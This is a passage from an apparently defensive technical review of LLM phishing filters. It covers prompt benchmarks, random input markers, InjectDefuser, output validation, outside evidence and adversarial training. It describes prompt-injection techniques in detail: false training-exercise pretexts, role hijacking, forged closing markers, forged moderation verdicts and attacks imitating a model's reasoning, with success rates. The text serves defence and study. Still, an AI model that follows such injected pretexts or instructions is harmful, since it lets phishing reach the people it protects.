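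The results give little reason to expect the same benefit with an LLM, because the study didn't test one as a classifier. The word-vector classifiers ignored any word they hadn't seen in training, so a misspelling could remove an important word from their input. An LLM can often still understand a misspelled word from its tokens, so it probably has less to gain from correction. Correction could also remove useful evidence. If the corrector changed a lookalike domain into the supplier's real name, it would erase the clearest sign that the invoice email was fraudulent. A team that wants to try spelling correction should give the model both the original and corrected text and measure the effect on its own mail.

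### What survives cleaning

After all the steps, the model still reads the sentence claiming that the invoice email is part of a training exercise, because the sentence is visible, correctly spelled, in the same alphabet as the rest, and present in both the source and the picture. Sanitisation checks how a message presents its text, so it cannot determine whether a plausible statement is true.

The filter also can't reliably inspect password-protected attachments, like the one in the campaign that Infosecurity Magazine reported. It can try words from the message as passwords, but the attacker can put the password in an image or send it separately. Blocking every locked file would stop legitimate payslips and medical records. The filter can instead hold locked files from unfamiliar senders, or at least mark them as uninspected so that the model doesn't treat them as clean.

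New encodings will also appear, because attackers can look for characters or formats that a filter doesn't handle. Cleaning software that removed zero-width spaces but not tag characters would have missed the Unicode campaign's trick. Comparing the source with the displayed email helps because it doesn't depend on a complete list of tricks. But it can't detect a visible code that the clerk would take for a reference number and a model could decode as an instruction, because the same characters appear in both versions.

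## Writing the model's instructions and checking its verdict against outside evidence

Cleaning leaves two of the invoice email's tricks in place: the visible claim that it is a training exercise, and a link whose domain matches the sender's. Whether a model counts either one in the email's favour depends partly on the system prompt. An operator can rewrite that prompt in an afternoon, so it is one of the easiest parts of a filter to change. But the prompt can only change how the model weighs the material it is given, and the attacker wrote most of that material.

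### How much the prompt changes

In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (March 2026), the independent researcher Ron Litvak introduced a benchmark called PhishNChips. He tested 11 models with 10 system prompts each on 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing, for 220,000 verdicts in total. For each email, the model had to decide whether to proceed with the link or block it. Litvak took the phishing links from public feeds of reported phishing sites, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote the emails around them. The models received the sender, subject, body and full link addresses, but no authentication results and no record of earlier mail.

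Six of the prompts set a general attitude. One told the model to protect the user and err on the side of caution, and another told it that it worked for a busy boss who valued efficiency. The table gives averages across the 11 models.

| Emphasis of the prompt | Phishing missed | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Security first | 7% | 57% |
| Balance of safety and productivity | 30% | 30% |
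| Trust in workplace context | 37% | 32% |
| Helpfulness | 40% | 36% |
| Bare description of the task | 43% | 23% |
| Efficiency | 55% | 26% |

GPT-4o-mini varied the most, missing under 1% of the phishing with the security prompt and 97% with the efficiency prompt. But Litvak's results imply that with the security prompt it also blocked about 83% of the legitimate mail. Much of the prompts' effect was to make the models block more or less mail of both kinds. Some prompts were worse overall, though. With the helpfulness prompt, the models missed more phishing and blocked more legitimate mail than with the balanced one.

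Litvak also tested changes to the system prompt and to the request that accompanies each email, separately and together, on two Gemini models. A security-oriented system prompt raised recall by an average of 32 points on one model and 37 on the other. Making the same change to the request instead added only 1 and 11 points. Changing both led to lower recall than changing the system prompt alone. On Gemini 3 Flash, recall fell from 98.5% to 85.7%. The comparison measured only recall, so some of the gain may again have come from blocking more legitimate mail.

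### Safetility and its 10% threshold

To rank the combinations of model and prompt, Litvak devised a score called Safetility:

Safetility = r² / (1 + (f/τ)⁵)

Here r is recall, f is the false positive rate and τ is a threshold he set at 10%. With its best prompt, GPT-4o-mini had 93.7% recall and a 3.8% false positive rate, so r² is 0.878, (0.038/0.10)⁵ is about 0.008, and the score is 0.878/1.008, or 87.1%. GPT-5.2 with the balanced prompt had 81.5% recall but blocked 22.2% of legitimate mail, and scored 1.2%.

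The fifth power makes the penalty very steep near 10% and almost flat well below it, so a filter that wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate mail scores practically the same as one that wrongly blocks 0.1%. The top-scoring combination, Grok 4.1 Fast with a prompt to block whenever in doubt, had a 5% false positive rate and a Safetility of 90.7%. In the earlier example of 100,000 messages a day, it would block 4,950 legitimate messages a day.

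Litvak advises organisations to choose their own threshold. At 0.1%, roughly the limit in the example, GPT-4o-mini's score would fall from 87.1% to about 0.000001%. The highest-scoring combination for each of the 11 models had a false positive rate of at least 0.6%, and even the one at 0.6% would score less than 0.01%. A 10% threshold might suit a model that receives only mail that other checks have already flagged as suspicious, but it is far too lenient for one that can quarantine any message on its own.

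### A rule that fitted the benchmark

GPT-4o-mini got its best result from a prompt that told it to base its decision "primarily" on whether the link's domain was consistent with the sender's. With the six general prompts, it had caught an average of only 32.8% of the phishing. The comparison uses the registrable domain, which is "example.com" in "login.example.com". *Comprehensive List of User Deception Techniques in Emails* (2026) identifies this as the most relevant part of a web address for detecting phishing, because it typically shows which site the link will open.

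Litvak argues that such a narrow instruction can make a good model worse, because Claude Haiku 4.5's recall fell from an average of 94.6% with the general prompts to 75.4% with the domain rule. But Haiku also blocked an average of 81.2% of legitimate mail with the general prompts, while his figures imply a rate of about 2.6% with the rule. Haiku was therefore not a good detector before the rule was added, so its drop in recall is weak evidence for his argument.

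The strength of a sign such as a domain mismatch depends on how much more common it is in phishing than in legitimate mail:

strength = share of phishing with the sign / share of legitimate mail with the sign

In the benchmark, the domains differed in 1.6% of the legitimate emails and about 92.7% of the phishing emails. A mismatch was about 58 times as common in phishing, which made it very strong evidence of phishing. But both shares can change. If 20% of an organisation's legitimate mail linked to another domain, the ratio would fall to 4.6. If every attacker made the domains match, a mismatch would no longer indicate phishing, and a match would not be evidence that an email was legitimate.

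Litvak tested the first change on another 100 synthetic legitimate emails, whose links led to other domains, such as those of document-sharing and meeting tools. GPT-4o-mini blocked 72% of them and Grok 4.1 Fast 89%, compared with 3.8% and 1.1% of the legitimate emails in the main benchmark. If a fifth of an organisation's legitimate mail were like this, GPT-4o-mini with the domain rule would block at least 14% of all its legitimate mail.

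### When attackers make the domains match

The second change is infrastructure phishing, as in the invoice email. Of the benchmark's 1,000 phishing emails, 73 were of this kind. Registering a domain costs about $10 a year, according to Litvak.

He writes in his abstract that domain-matching defences lose "up to half their recall" on these emails, but a chart for GPT-4o-mini shows a much larger fall, from 93.7% to 30.1%. "Up to half" describes the average across the 11 models, which fell from 84.6% on ordinary phishing to 43.1% on infrastructure phishing. With a second version of the prompt, which also warned the model not to trust the email's content, the average fell from 92.4% to 46.5%. GPT-4o-mini did worse than average. The chart also understates its fall, because the 93.7% covers all 1,000 phishing emails, including the 73 infrastructure phishing emails. GPT-4o-mini caught 98.7% of the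 other 927 but only 30.1% of the 73, a loss of about 70% of its recall.

With only a bare description of the task, the models caught an average of 81.2% of the 73 emails, compared with 54.9% of the ordinary phishing, so these emails weren't especially hard to recognise. The domain rule apparently made the models ignore evidence they would otherwise have used. Litvak searched 281 of the longer answers that had let infrastructure phishing through and reports that 98% cited matching domains as evidence of legitimacy. He seems to have reached that figure by counting a broad set of keywords, including "no red flags", and the most common single pattern in his breakdown appears in 65% of the answers. In about a tenth of the answers, the model mentioned something suspicious, such as an odd link path, but dismissed it because the domains matched.

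Litvak tried to fix the prompt by keeping the domain rule but adding a warning that attackers can register matching domains. Under the new instructions, the model had to consider whether the domain was well known, whether the email contained a sensitive request and whether the context was plausible, and it could block an email even if the domains matched.

| Model | Ordinary phishing caught, original rule | Infrastructure phishing caught, original rule | Infrastructure phishing caught, repaired rule | Legitimate mail blocked, repaired rule |
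|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.4% | 6.8% | 57.5% | 2.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 82.4% | 19.2% | 65.8% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.7% | 30.1% | 76.7% | 8.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 77.3% | 19.2% | 84.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.8% | 13.7% | 90.4% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.9% | 47.9% | 98.6% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.1% | 94.5% | 91.8% | 38.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78.7% | 35.6% | 94.5% | 51.1% |
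| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.1% | 65.8% | 98.6% | 51.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76.4% | 63.0% | 95.9% | 67.6% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 92.3% | 78.1% | 98.6% | 79.9% |

The repair raised recall on infrastructure phishing for 10 of the 11 models, but every model that caught more than 90% of it after the repair also blocked more than a fifth of legitimate mail. Operators therefore need to retest a prompt that worked on one model before using it on another, including when a vendor replaces the model behind a filter.

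Litvak describes Qwen3 as effectively immune to infrastructure phishing and suggests using it to recheck mail that another model has approved, though he didn't test this arrangement. His figures imply that Qwen3 blocked about 43% of legitimate mail with the original rule, so its recall may be due more to blocking too much mail in general than to being better at telling phishing from legitimate mail.

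### The ten hardest cases

Litvak then retested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast on ten infrastructure phishing emails that all three had missed with the repaired prompt. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini each missed nine of them again, and Grok missed seven. He presents this as evidence of a limit on what prompts can achieve, but high failure rates were almost certain because he chose emails the models had already missed. These rates can't be used as an estimate for infrastructure phishing in general. With the same prompt, GPT-4o-mini missed 17 of 73 infrastructure phishing emails. Some verdicts changed on the second run, so the models weren't fully consistent even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

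The models' explanations are more informative than the rates. GPT-4o-mini described an unfamiliar domain as "established" without registration records to consult. The emails asked for nothing sensitive, only that the recipient review a proposal or some meeting notes, and the request for a password came on the linked page. The models also couldn't tell whether the recipient knew the sender or had attended the meeting. All three questions in the repaired prompt therefore depended on information the models didn't have.

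Litvak describes these ten as real phishing emails, but only the links came from real campaigns. At least one of the 73 may not be true infrastructure phishing. Its sender and link both use the domain flow.page, and the link looks like a user's page on a shared hosting service. If so, an attacker could publish a page there but probably couldn't send authenticated mail from the domain.

### Marking the message as untrusted

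Instructions can also tell the model which part of its input to distrust. The filter puts a marker before and after the email, and the system prompt states that everything between the markers is data, not instructions. If the markers are fixed, an attacker who learns them can put a fake closing marker in the email, followed by text that appears to come from the operator.

The solution is to generate a new random identifier for every message and include it in both markers. *MetaPI* (2026) notes that text written before the run can't contain the right identifier. A standard random identifier has 122 random bits, so an attacker has practically no chance of guessing it. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (2026) considers an attacker who extracts a marker from one of the model's responses and reuses it, so the filter should never use the same one twice. The mailbox assistant in *LLMail-Inject*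 marked the whole text of each email by replacing its spaces with a random string.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that even an unforgeable marker works only if the model responds to it as intended. For any way of marking text, some possible model reacts to the marked text exactly as another model reacts to the raw text. The protection therefore depends on an assumption about the model that the proof can't establish.

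*AgentShield* (2026) found that marking had inconsistent effects across models and in one case increased the attack success rate. Nasr and colleagues measured success rates as low as 1% for fixed attacks on defences of this kind, but human testers found 265 successful attacks on marking.

Marking is also aimed mainly at commands. *PARSE* (2026) observes that marking gives the model no signal when the attack resembles ordinary content, as the training-exercise claim does.

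### InjectDefuser

The most detailed test of marking in phishing detection concerns websites, not email. In *Clouding the Mirror*, Takashi Koide, Hiroki Nakano and Daiki Chiba combined it with two other defences in a system called InjectDefuser. They sorted the attacks into five main categories:

- legitimate pretexting, which presents the phishing site as research, training or a demonstration
- role hijacking, which gives the model another role or a laxer standard
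- safety policy triggering, which makes the model or a content filter refuse to answer
- tool or function hijacking, which changes the format of the answer so that other software can't read it
- content flooding, which sets the model long tasks that use up its time or output limit

Hiding the text from people and faking the boundary of the page make the main techniques more effective. The strongest category was legitimate pretexting, which is another name for a false pretext. With a minimal prompt, it succeeded 58.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 97.3% against Grok 4 Fast.

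InjectDefuser's first defence is its prompt, which marks the page's HTML with unpredictable identifiers, splits the web address into its parts, and tells the model to ignore any instructions or pretexts it finds. For the second, the system looks for a brand name in the page's title and metadata, retrieves that brand's genuine domains from a database, and adds them to the prompt for comparison. The third, output validation, checks that the model's answer has the required format.

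Koide and colleagues built 2,000 test pages by placing 25 attack messages in eight positions on imitations of ten well-known login pages. They made another 225 pages by adding attacks to 25 real phishing sites, all of which every model had correctly identified without the attacks. Any answer other than a clear phishing verdict, including a refusal, counted as a success for the attacker. They measured false positives on 250 legitimate, little-known websites. The table compares a minimal prompt with InjectDefuser.

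| Model | Attack success, test pages | Attack success, real phishing sites | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% → 0.3% | 52.0% → 8.9% | 1.6% → 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% → 26.1% | 70.2% → 25.8% | 5.2% → 4.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% → 36.7% | 67.1% → 20.4% | 6.5% → 25.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% → 61.7% | 77.8% → 48.0% | 2.0% → 3.6% |

A longer prompt alone was less reliable. Detailed instructions for examining a page, taken from earlier work, cut attack success on the test pages to 10.1% for GPT-5 but raised it to 76.2% for Grok 4 Fast.

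InjectDefuser helped every model, but only GPT-5 came close to resisting the attacks on the test pages, and it did much worse on the real sites. The test pages were probably easy to recognise because they imitated some of the most familiar brands on domains made of random letters. The real sites covered only three of the five categories, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but 8.9% is the more realistic figure. Part of Gemma's improvement may have come from a greater tendency to flag any site, since it wrongly flagged a quarter of the legitimate ones.

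Koide and colleagues used fixed, single-step messages and state that they didn't cover adaptive or multi-stage attacks. The defence also had an advantage because its prompt warns specifically about the research, education and demonstration pretexts used in the test messages. An attacker could use a pretext that the prompt doesn't mention. The main results are for all three defences together, so they don't show how much each one contributed.

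*Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) tested a pretext in email by adding one sentence to phishing emails saying that they were training examples. Depending on the model, LLMs then missed between 0% and 28% of the emails they had previously flagged, while Llama Guard 3, a model built to classify unsafe content, missed 62%. An automated search for effective attacks succeeded on 13 to 20 of 50 emails against GPT-6 Astra, so an attacker who keeps trying can mislead even a leading model of late 2026.

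With GPT-5, InjectDefuser took an average of 14.65 seconds per website, including 3.08 seconds of its own processing outside the model. It added at least 573 tokens to each prompt, which cost about $0.00072, or $72 a day for 100,000 messages. At that speed and volume, a filter would have to process about 17 messages at once on average, and more at busy times. An email without a screenshot might take less time, but Koide and colleagues didn't measure that.

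### Checking the form of the answer

In output validation, ordinary code checks the model's answer before anything acts on it. InjectDefuser requires a true-or-false verdict, a risk score from 0 to 10, a brand name and an explanation, with no extra fields. The code can repair a small formatting error, but it treats a serious violation as a possible sign of manipulation. In one attack, GPT-5 gave a nonsense word instead of a verdict, even though its explanation listed signs of phishing. A program that treated anything other than "true" as "safe" would have let that page through.

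Models also give unusable answers even when nobody is attacking them. In Litvak's benchmark, Llama 4 Scout followed the required format in only 79.8% of its answers and Mistral Small 3.2 in 89.3%, while five of the other models did so in at least 99.8%. Litvak used other models to interpret the answers that broke the format, which a live filter might not have time to do.

Researchers treat such answers differently, which affects their results. Koide and colleagues count them as successful attacks, whereas *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* excludes them from its analysis. The attack success rate in that study therefore leaves out any injection that broke the model's output.

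Validation can't detect a wrong verdict if the answer is correctly formatted and consistent. It can find some contradictions, such as a "safe" verdict with a risk score of 9, and the filter can hold those messages for another check. But if the training-exercise claim has led the model to a wrong verdict, the verdict, score and explanation will probably agree, and the answer will pass.

### Facts from outside the message

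To check the model's verdict, the filter needs information that the attacker can't change just by rewriting the email. Litvak recommends domain-age lookups, threat feeds and link analysis, but he tested none of them. Al Barwani and colleagues provide some support, since they found that reputation data and similar past emails reduced false alarms, but their test included no attempts to mislead the model.

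*LEGION* (2026) describes a 19-step procedure for investigating a phishing alert that includes several such lookups. They profile each external sender, retrieve a 30-day history of phishing indicators for the sender's domain, search threat feeds for the sender's address, the domain and every link, and identify who else received mail from that sender in the past week.

Domain age is one of the simplest of these facts. Registration records show the age of the invoice email's domain, and the attacker can't backdate them. The attacker can register a domain months in advance or buy an old one, but that takes time or money. Suppose that 30% of phishing and 0.3% of legitimate mail comes from domains less than a month old. In the 100,000-message example, that would be 300 phishing messages and 297 legitimate ones. A new domain would then be a good reason to look more closely, but not enough by itself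 to quarantine a message.

Past correspondence is harder to fake because the organisation keeps the record. The filter can check whether the sender's domain has written before and whether anyone replied. These checks matter because recent models seem especially vulnerable to false claims of earlier contact. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested six models as inbox assistants, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. All six safely handled every phishing email from older public collections. The researchers then had another model improve the attacks based on each assistant's behaviour, without any prompt injection. Four of the six did much worse against the improved attacks, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash remained comparatively stable.

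Emails that presented a request as part of work already under way were more likely to get past the assistants. Tan and colleagues tested this by changing the framing of one set of attacks. GPT-5.4 detected 25% of the original emails, 58% when the claim of ongoing work was removed, and 100% when it was replaced with authority and urgency. The groups were small, apparently about a dozen phishing emails each, but the result makes sense. Older phishing is full of urgent demands, while a reference to last Thursday's meeting looks normal unless someone checks whether the sender has ever been in touch.

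Threat feeds are lists of domains, addresses and links that others have reported. An attacker can't remove an entry, but a new domain won't have one yet, so the model shouldn't treat a missing entry as evidence of safety. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (2026) found phishing kits on varied infrastructure behind content delivery networks, which are shared services that host pages for many customers, and noted that this makes blocklists less effective.

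In link analysis, a scanner opens the page in an isolated browser and examines what it does. The attacker has to show the victim the login page, so this evidence is hard to remove altogether. However, the attacker can still show the scanner a decoy, as Athena StealthRoute does. *MemoPhishAgent* (2026) also notes that the malicious step may be behind a redirect or on another page of the site, so the scanner has to follow links beyond the first page.

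Link analysis can also catch attacks that the other lookups miss. *TraceScope* (2026) describes a fake login page for the telecommunications company Orange, hosted on a GoDaddy subdomain. The main domain belonged to an established provider, so its age would not have raised suspicion, but the page sent passwords to an unrelated address.

The same problem affects lists of trusted domains. The pipeline in *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (2026) first compares a link with 10,000 popular domains and skips all later checks if it finds a match, so a phishing form on a popular document-sharing service could pass. The next check is more useful against the invoice email because it flags domains that differ by one character from a domain on the list. An ordinary supplier is unlikely to be among the 10,000, so the organisation would have to add its own suppliers'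 domains.

InjectDefuser's retrieved list has a similar gap. It helps when a page imitates a brand in the database, but if an attacker invents a consulting firm and registers a domain for it, there is no genuine domain to compare. Only facts such as the domain's age and the lack of earlier contact then count against the message.

### Giving the evidence to the model

The filter's code should do the lookups itself and put the results outside the marked email text. For the invoice email, it might report that the domain is a week old, differs by one letter from a known supplier's, and has never sent the organisation email before. If a lookup fails, the code should report the result as unknown, so that the model doesn't treat missing information as evidence that the email is safe.

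An attacker can write fake results in the email. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, a forged verdict attributed to an earlier moderation step misled Jev, the decision model that Malik and colleagues tested, on 24% of the phishing emails it had flagged. The random markers give a model a way to distinguish real results from forged ones, but the forged ones may still mislead it. For the most important facts, the code can apply a rule without relying on the model. For example, it might hold any message from a new domain that closely resembles a supplier's, even if the model judges the message safe.

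More evidence could also make some models too suspicious, as the repaired prompt did. Litvak raises this as an open question. A team should therefore remeasure the false positive rate after adding each lookup, using legitimate mail that includes messages from new suppliers and first-time senders.

### When the sender's account is genuine

Several outside facts stop being useful if the attacker takes over a real account. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (2019) defines lateral phishing as phishing sent from a compromised but legitimate account. *Semantic Superiority vs. Forensic Efficiency* (2025) describes vendor email compromise, in which attackers use such accounts to send fraudulent invoices. If the invoice email came from the supplier's own mailbox, it would pass authentication and most of the lookups.

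| Outside fact | Attacker with a new domain | Attacker in the supplier's mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| Domain age | Counts against the message | Counts in its favour |
| Past correspondence | None | Genuine, and the attacker can quote it |
| Threat feeds | Often no entry yet | No entry for the sender, though a link may have one |
| Link analysis | Can expose a fake login page | Can still expose one, but finds nothing if the email only gives new bank details |

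A filter that gives a good sender history too much weight could therefore make this attack easier. It needs to check whether the message fits the sender's usual behaviour, as well as whether the sender is familiar. *Filter-then-Verify* (2026) tested this on simulated attacks from compromised internal accounts. With one standard for all users, its system had 75.0% recall and 70.8% precision. Comparing each user with their own past behaviour raised recall to 83.3% and precision to 78.4%. The system still missed one attack in six, and the researchers warn that a lower threshold would cause a prohibitive number of false positives.

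The filter can also compare the request with the recipient's job. *An LLM Agent-based Framework for Whaling Countermeasures* (2026) proposes this for phishing aimed at senior people, using a profile of each person's role, authority and work cycles. But this check would help less against a phishing email that asks an accounts clerk to pay an invoice, because paying invoices is part of the clerk's job.

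If the email gives new bank details for the supplier, code can compare the account number with the organisation's payment records. An attacker with access to the supplier's mailbox can't alter those records. But suppliers sometimes change banks, and nothing in the email can show whether this one has.

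## Training the model to resist manipulation

Cleaning, prompts and outside evidence change only what the model reads. Its developer can also train the model itself on attacks, so that it learns to answer correctly despite them. Ideally, the model would then still label the invoice email "phishing" even if the attacker added a hidden command, a page of newsletter text or the training-exercise claim. How well this works depends largely on which attacks the developer includes in the training.

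### The training loop

In adversarial training, the developer generates attacks that work on the current model, pairs each with the answer the model should have given, trains the model on those pairs, and then repeats the process with the new version.

Training data, like a test set, needs legitimate mail that resembles attacks. If every training email that mentions an AI model is phishing, the model may learn to flag any email that mentions one.

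Madry and colleagues gave the standard mathematical form of this training in 2018, for image classifiers. For an email filter, it becomes

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_(s∈S) L(f_θ(I, x ∥ s), y) ]

where

- θ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts
- I, x and s are, as before, the operator's instructions, the email and the attacker's added text
- y is the email's correct verdict, and S is the set of all additions the attacker could make
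- f_θ(I, x ∥ s) is the model's output for the instructions and the altered email
- L is the loss, which grows as the model gives the correct verdict a lower probability
- E is the average over the emails in the training data

The inner part, max, searches for the addition to each email that raises the loss on the model's verdict the most. The outer part, min, adjusts the weights to minimize the average of these highest losses.

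Suppose the model gives "phishing" a probability of 0.95 when the invoice email contains a hidden command, 0.70 when it contains newsletter text and 0.20 when it claims to be a training exercise. A common loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, which gives 0.05, 0.36 and 1.61. The search should pick the training-exercise claim because it has the highest loss, and training should then raise the model's probability for that case. If the developer never thought to try that claim, the search would pick the newsletter text, and the worst weakness might remain.

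### Why text makes the search hard

An attacker can change every pixel of an image slightly and use calculus to find which small changes raise the loss fastest. Words can't be changed gradually in this way. A passage of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10¹⁰⁰ possible versions, so the developer can try only a tiny fraction of them. The set S is also hard to define for text. Image researchers can limit how far each pixel may change, but an email attacker can write anything that still deceives the recipient.

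Shi and colleagues also had trouble refining their attacks on Gemini. An attack either produced the exact function call they wanted or failed, so most failures gave no hint of how to improve. They tried counting how many characters separated the model's answer from the target. But the model often produced the right call with the word "PLACEHOLDER" where the private data should have been, and they couldn't tell whether such an attack was worth developing further.

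The developer of a filter has a better signal, because the probability of a "safe" verdict can rise gradually as an attack improves. This makes attacks easier to refine but doesn't show which kinds of attack the search has missed.

Some researchers avoid searching through words. Shi and colleagues describe how Xhonneux and colleagues instead altered the numbers that represent words inside the model, while Casper and colleagues altered the model's hidden layers. Xhonneux and colleagues found signs that the resistance carried over to attacks in ordinary text. But neither method can guarantee a correct answer to every possible message, and Shi and colleagues note that such formal guarantees exist only for small models in toy settings.

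### Training against obeying and against believing

Three kinds of training are relevant to an email filter, and they don't all correct the same failure.

| Kind of training | What the model learns from | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction ranking | Conflicting instructions, with the higher-ranking one as the one to follow | Obeying the message |
| Preference training on injected inputs | An input with an injection, a good response and a bad one | Obeying the message |
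| Training a phishing classifier | Reworded or generated phishing, labelled as phishing | Believing the message |

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed an "instruction hierarchy", in which the model learns to prioritize the operator's instructions over the user's, and both over anything in an email or web page. Shi and colleagues report that this improved resistance to manipulation with minimal harm to performance when nobody was attacking.

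StruQ, by Sizhe Chen and colleagues, gives the model separate sections for instructions and data. Reserved tokens mark the sections, and ordinary code removes those tokens from the data so that an attacker can't fake them. The developer then trains the model on examples that have an extra instruction in the data section and a correct response that follows only the instruction in the instruction section.

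SecAlign, from several of the same researchers, also shows the model what not to do. Each training example has an input z that contains an injection, a good response g that follows the operator, and a bad response b that follows the injection. The loss is

−log σ( β [ log(π_θ(g | z) / π_ref(g | z)) − log(π_θ(b | z) / π_ref(b | z)) ] )

Here π_θ(g | z) is the probability that the model being trained gives response g to input z, and π_ref(g | z) is the same probability for the model before this training. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes from the original model.

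At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose training raises the probability of the good response from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowers that of the bad one from 0.6 to 0.1. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.56. Making the good response more likely, the bad one less likely, or both reduces the loss.

This training makes injections harder but doesn't stop them all. In *LLMail-Inject*, 32% of the replayed attacks still succeeded against Meta SecAlign, and adaptive attacks beat most of the twelve published defences that Nasr and colleagues tested.

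Both methods also let the developer create training examples automatically, because the developer inserts the injected instruction and always knows that following it is wrong. The developer can't do the same for false pretexts, because a claim that an email is part of a training exercise may be true. The developer could still use SecAlign's loss on emails that make such claims, with "phishing" as the good response and "safe" as the bad one, but would first need to know which emails really were phishing. The model would then be learning to detect phishing, which is the task of the third kind of training.

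### Google's training of Gemini 2.5

Shi and colleagues' May 2025 report describes in detail the adversarial training of Gemini, a widely used model. In the email scenario, a user asks Gemini to summarise their last email, and the attacker's email is designed to make Gemini send the attacker private data from earlier in the conversation, such as a passport number, social security number or password reset token. A second scenario used calendar events in a similar way.

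They built attacks with several automated methods:

- Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) uses one model to write injections and another to discard weak ones and suggest changes, based only on the target's text.
- Actor-Critic also pairs a writer with a critic, but gives them the probability that the attack will succeed.
- Beam Search adds random tokens to a plain request and keeps those that raise this probability.
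- Linear Generation rewrites successful attacks for new situations, which produced many thousands of training examples.

Each attack had to work across many conversations with different private data. The researchers could build a highly successful attack against an undefended Gemini 2.0 for less than $10.

The researchers generated training responses by running the model with a warning in its prompt not to reveal private information. They kept only the responses in which it ignored the injection and completed the user's request. Because the model had written these responses itself, training on them was less likely to disturb its normal behaviour. The researchers also used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries responses and is rewarded for good ones.

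The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The table shows the success rate of each method's best attack, with passport numbers as the target. The attacks on Gemini 2.5 were adaptive, meaning the researchers built them against the trained model.

| Scenario | Attack method | Gemini 2.0, before | Gemini 2.5, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
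| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues summarise this as an average reduction of about 47%, meaning percentage points, from 89% to 42%. But an attacker can choose the best method, and TAP still succeeded more than half the time with email and almost always with the calendar. Training worked best against Beam Search's random strings, which are also the easiest to spot by other means. Attacks in ordinary language, which an email attacker would be more likely to write, remained much more effective.

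Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) says the goal is to make attacks harder and more expensive. Measured by the number of queries, the best attack didn't become more expensive to build. For the email scenario, building it with TAP took 2,700 queries on Gemini 2.0 and 2,160 on Gemini 2.5.

Shi and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 with attacks built against Gemini 2.0. On 1,799 prompts with tools that the training had not covered, these attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The researchers write that without adaptive tests, they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness.

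As evidence that the training did not noticeably harm performance on ordinary tasks, the researchers cite the model's score of 1392 on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences between chatbot answers. That score matched those of other top models, but it doesn't show how the same model would have scored without the training, and it doesn't measure false positives on email. The table can't isolate the training's effect either, because Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 differ in many other ways. The researchers think Gemini 2.5's greater general ability made it more vulnerable to the attacks in ordinary language.

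In the calendar scenario, putting the warning back into the prompt cut TAP's success rate on Gemini 2.5 from 94.6% to 6.2%. The warning alone had reduced the rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so most of the protection in that test came from the prompt. The result may not apply to a filter, because the warning prohibited a specific action, revealing private data, while a filter must be able to return either verdict.

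Shi and colleagues list other limits. They used the same attack methods in training and testing, so protection against other methods is "unquantifiable". Their attacks were meant to trigger only one extra function call in a single turn, and most of the work covered text alone.

### Training an attacker and defender together

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a more automated version of the loop, in which an attacking model learned by playing against a group of defending models. The attacker earned rewards for causing valid failures, such as a successful prompt injection, and the defenders earned rewards for resisting while still completing their original task. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find new attacks to keep earning rewards.

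The second half of the defenders' reward matters because a model that refuses everything is hard to attack but useless. A filter that flags every message as phishing would be similarly hard to attack, so its training needs a comparable reward for letting legitimate mail through.

OpenAI then used the finished attacker, GPT-Red, to train GPT-5.6. In a copy of an earlier public contest, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered attacks that imitate the target model's own reasoning. These worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6. The fake document-sharing emails that Sublime Security found may have been an attempt at the same kind of attack.

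OpenAI says ordinary abilities were unaffected and that it tested for unnecessary refusals, but the post gives no figures for either. The company has also applied the loop to a live product, releasing a newly trained model for the agent in its Atlas browser after automated testing uncovered a new class of injections.

### Injection resistance in 2026 models

Developers now publish injection tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, and OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the security company Gray Swan's results for Google's latest models.

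| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,130 attacks selected from a public contest | Up to 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Automated attacks, 40 coding scenarios | 200 per scenario | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5 | Automated attacks, 14 computer-use scenarios | 200 per scenario | 0.54% of attempts, 1 scenario |
| Claude Opus 5 | Attacks by professional testers, 129 browser scenarios | 10 per scenario | 3.70% of attempts, 11 scenarios |
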